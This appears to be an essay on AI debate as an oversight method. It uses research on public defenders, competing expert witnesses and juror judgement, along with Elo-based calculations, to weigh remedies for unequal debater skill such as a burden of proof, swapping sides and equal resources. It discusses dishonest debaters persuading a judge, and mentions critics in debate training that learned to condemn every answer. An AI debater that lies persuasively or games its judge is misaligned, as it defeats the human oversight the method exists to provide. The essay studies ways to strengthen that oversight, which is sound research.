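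Anderson and Heaton also analysed their data with the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment, and got much smaller effects. Selection bias had apparently hidden part of the difference lawyers make. They cite a 2007 study of federal courts by Radha Iyengar, which also used random assignment and also found that public defenders got better results than appointed lawyers.

For a rough comparison with AI debaters, suppose that appointed lawyers' clients have a 60% murder conviction rate. A 19% reduction would lower it to about 49%, a shift of 80 Elo points. That is slightly more than the advantage of arguing for the truth when the debaters are evenly matched and the judge is right 60% of the time. With a starting rate of 80%, the shift would be about 135 points. Both starting rates are hypothetical, and a trial differs from a debate in many ways, but a gap of this size would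 be enough to decide many close cases.

### Why the public defenders did better

The Defender Association's homicide unit had about ten experienced lawyers, who worked on each case in pairs. They had help as needed from investigators and from specialists who gather evidence for a lighter sentence. Everyone in the unit received a salary. The unit had some money of its own to hire expert witnesses, but an appointed lawyer had to ask a judge to approve and fund them.

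Anderson and Heaton interviewed judges, public defenders and appointed lawyers about the reasons for the gap. The interviews pointed to institutional reasons why appointed lawyers were less likely to prepare a case as well as public defenders: conflicts of interest, the relative isolation in which appointed lawyers worked, and payment for lawyers, investigators and experts. An appointed lawyer depended on judges both for cases and for permission to spend money, so a vigorous defence could harm the lawyer's own interests.

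The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia defendants with court-appointed lawyers fare worse in murder trials, study says* (2011) reported that Anderson, one of the two researchers, was a lawyer at the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004, in a unit that handled federal appeals in death-penalty cases. This is more reason for caution about the explanations, which involve judgement, than about the estimated effects, which rely on the queue used to assign cases.

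If the explanation is right, the public defenders' lead came largely from preparation. Two equally talented lawyers would be unevenly matched if only one of them could pay an investigator. Two copies of the same AI model can also be unevenly matched if one gets more time to search or more attempts at each argument.

We can't tell from the study whether stronger lawyers made verdicts more accurate, because we don't know which defendants were actually guilty. Public defenders got better results for murder defendants than appointed lawyers did, but they could have done so by protecting innocent clients, by helping guilty ones, or both. The study does show that the courts failed to compensate for the difference between lawyers, even in the most serious cases.

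### Experts who compete for a jury's trust

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports laboratory experiments in which experts competed to influence people who played jurors, on questions with known answers. Competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions. This happened even though game theory gives a reason to expect no benefit. An expert who gains by persuading has the same motive to speak whether the claim is true or false, so jurors who understand the motive should ignore what the expert says.

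Boudreau and McCubbins's next study, *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), compared more and less sophisticated jurors. It found that competing testimony alone did not enable unsophisticated people to decide as sophisticated people would. An opponent can improve the available information, but the listener still has to use it. This agrees with the rising line for judges in Engels and colleagues' debates.

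Opposing experts can appear to improve jurors' judgement without doing so. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research by the psychologist Margaret Kovera and others, describes studies in which an expert presents flawed research. Opposing experts point out the flaws when asked to testify, but their testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general without making them better at telling good research from bad. Cross-examination does not seem to help jurors with this either.

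Suppose jurors believe 80% of sound studies and 70% of flawed ones. If an opponent's criticism lowers these figures to 60% and 50%, jurors accept fewer flawed studies but are no better at telling them from sound ones. If it lowers them to 75% and 40%, jurors do tell them apart better. A developer testing AI debate who counted only the wrong answers a critic stopped would see both results as improvements. Critics that learned to condemn every solution during debate training had the first effect.

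The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* is less negative, concluding that opposing testimony and cross-examination help jurors see flaws, but only some of the time.

### Which gaps a judge can correct for

Knowing which debater is stronger helps a judge less than one might expect. The hypothetical debate from the start has a truth advantage of 100 points, a 200-point gap in skill, and even odds that the stronger debater has the right answer. The stronger debater wins about three quarters of the time, and those verdicts are right 57% of the time. When the weaker debater wins, the verdict is right 70% of the time, because a weaker debater seldom wins when arguing for the wrong answer.

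Whether the advocates are AI models or lawyers, whoever judges them should still choose the side that argued more convincingly. Knowing that one advocate is stronger changes only how confident to be in the verdict. A developer who has rated the debaters could trust a verdict more when the weaker one wins than when the stronger one does. Jurors usually see a lawyer in only one trial, so they have no such ratings.

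A juror who notices that the prosecutor speaks better than the defence lawyer can try to discount the eloquence, but can't adjust for evidence that nobody presented, such as the testimony of a witness the defence never found. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers apparently fell short in preparation. The honest debaters in Khan and colleagues' failed debates mostly had a similar problem, because they picked poor quotations.

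A judge who is less capable than both debaters can't correct for that gap alone either, and can at best refuse to decide.

### A burden of proof

Criminal courts deliberately favour the defence. The prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can win without proving anything. In an AI debate, the equivalent would be to accept a proposer's answer only if the case for it is clearly better than the critic's case against it.

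The table shows acceptance rates in the Elo model if this rule lowers the proposer's rating by 200 points. The truth advantage is again 100 points. The first figure in each cell is the rate without the burden of proof, and the second is the rate with it.

| Who is stronger by 200 points | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% → 15% | 64% → 36% |
| Proposer | 64% → 36% | 85% → 64% |
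| Critic | 15% → 5% | 36% → 15% |

The rule works well against a strong proposer who lies, almost halving the number of wrong answers that get through. But if the critic is the stronger debater and lies, the rule blocks most of the few correct answers that had survived without it. A burden of proof therefore suits decisions where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as a developer's decision whether to run code that could do serious damage. It is a poor way to correct for unequal skill when either side may be the stronger.

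The Philadelphia study also shows that a large gap can remain under such a rule. The burden of proof favoured every defendant equally, but the choice of lawyer still changed the chance of a life sentence by more than half.

### Swapping the sides

Reedi and colleagues rated debaters by having them argue questions twice, swapping answers in between. A developer who doesn't know the right answer could use the same procedure to catch verdicts that depend on the debaters' skill. If the judge picks the same debater both times, it has endorsed both answers, and the developer should discard the result. If it picks the same answer both times, that answer won with both the stronger and the weaker debater arguing for it.

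With a 200-point gap and a truth advantage of 100, the judge is right 85% of the time when the stronger debater has the correct answer and 36% of the time when the weaker one has it. If the two verdicts are independent, they agree on about 40% of questions, and the agreed answer is right in 76% of those cases. A perfectly matched pair that debates every question twice also gets 76% of its agreed answers right. The gap in skill cancels out, because whatever it adds to the odds in one debate it takes away in the other:

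odds that an agreed answer is right = 10^((T + D)/400) × 10^((T − D)/400) = 10^(2T/400)

A mismatch reduces the number of questions that get an answer. The two debates agree on 54% of questions when the debaters are evenly matched, 40% when the gap is 200 points, and only 19% when it is 400. The cancellation also assumes that both debaters have the same truth advantage and that the judge's errors in the two debates are unrelated. That second assumption fails if the judge favours a false answer regardless of who defends it, because the judge will then pick it both times.

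Repeating a debate with the sides swapped is one of the few remedies for unequal advocates that are easier to apply to AI models than to lawyers, because courts can't try a defendant twice with the lawyers exchanged.

### Equal resources and awkward questions

The obvious remedy for unequal preparation is to give both sides the same resources. For lawyers, that could mean funding for investigators and experts without the need for a judge's approval. Anderson and Heaton suggest that policymakers look to fields such as medicine, which have tried to make results depend less on the skill of any one professional. For AI debaters, equal resources would include the same access to documents and tools, the same time to reason, and the same number of draft arguments to choose from. But when the debaters can write out an argument in full, doubly-efficient debate requires only that the honest side have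 enough computing power, however much the other side has.

The judge's rules can also help the side with more evidence. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagines a politician listening to two economists who support their positions with historical examples. The politician could announce that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The rule has nothing to do with economics, but the economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have one that fits.

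Suppose 20 good examples support the right position and five support the wrong one, and each example has a one in ten chance of meeting the arbitrary condition. The economist who is right then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of having at least one suitable example, compared with 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) for the one who is wrong. The rule makes it harder to win with a few well-rehearsed points.

But the rule rewards only the examples an advocate can find. If the honest economist is the weaker researcher and knows only five of the 20 examples, both have a 41% chance and being right is no longer an advantage. If the dishonest economist can also invent examples that the politician can't check, the rule gives the dishonest economist the advantage.
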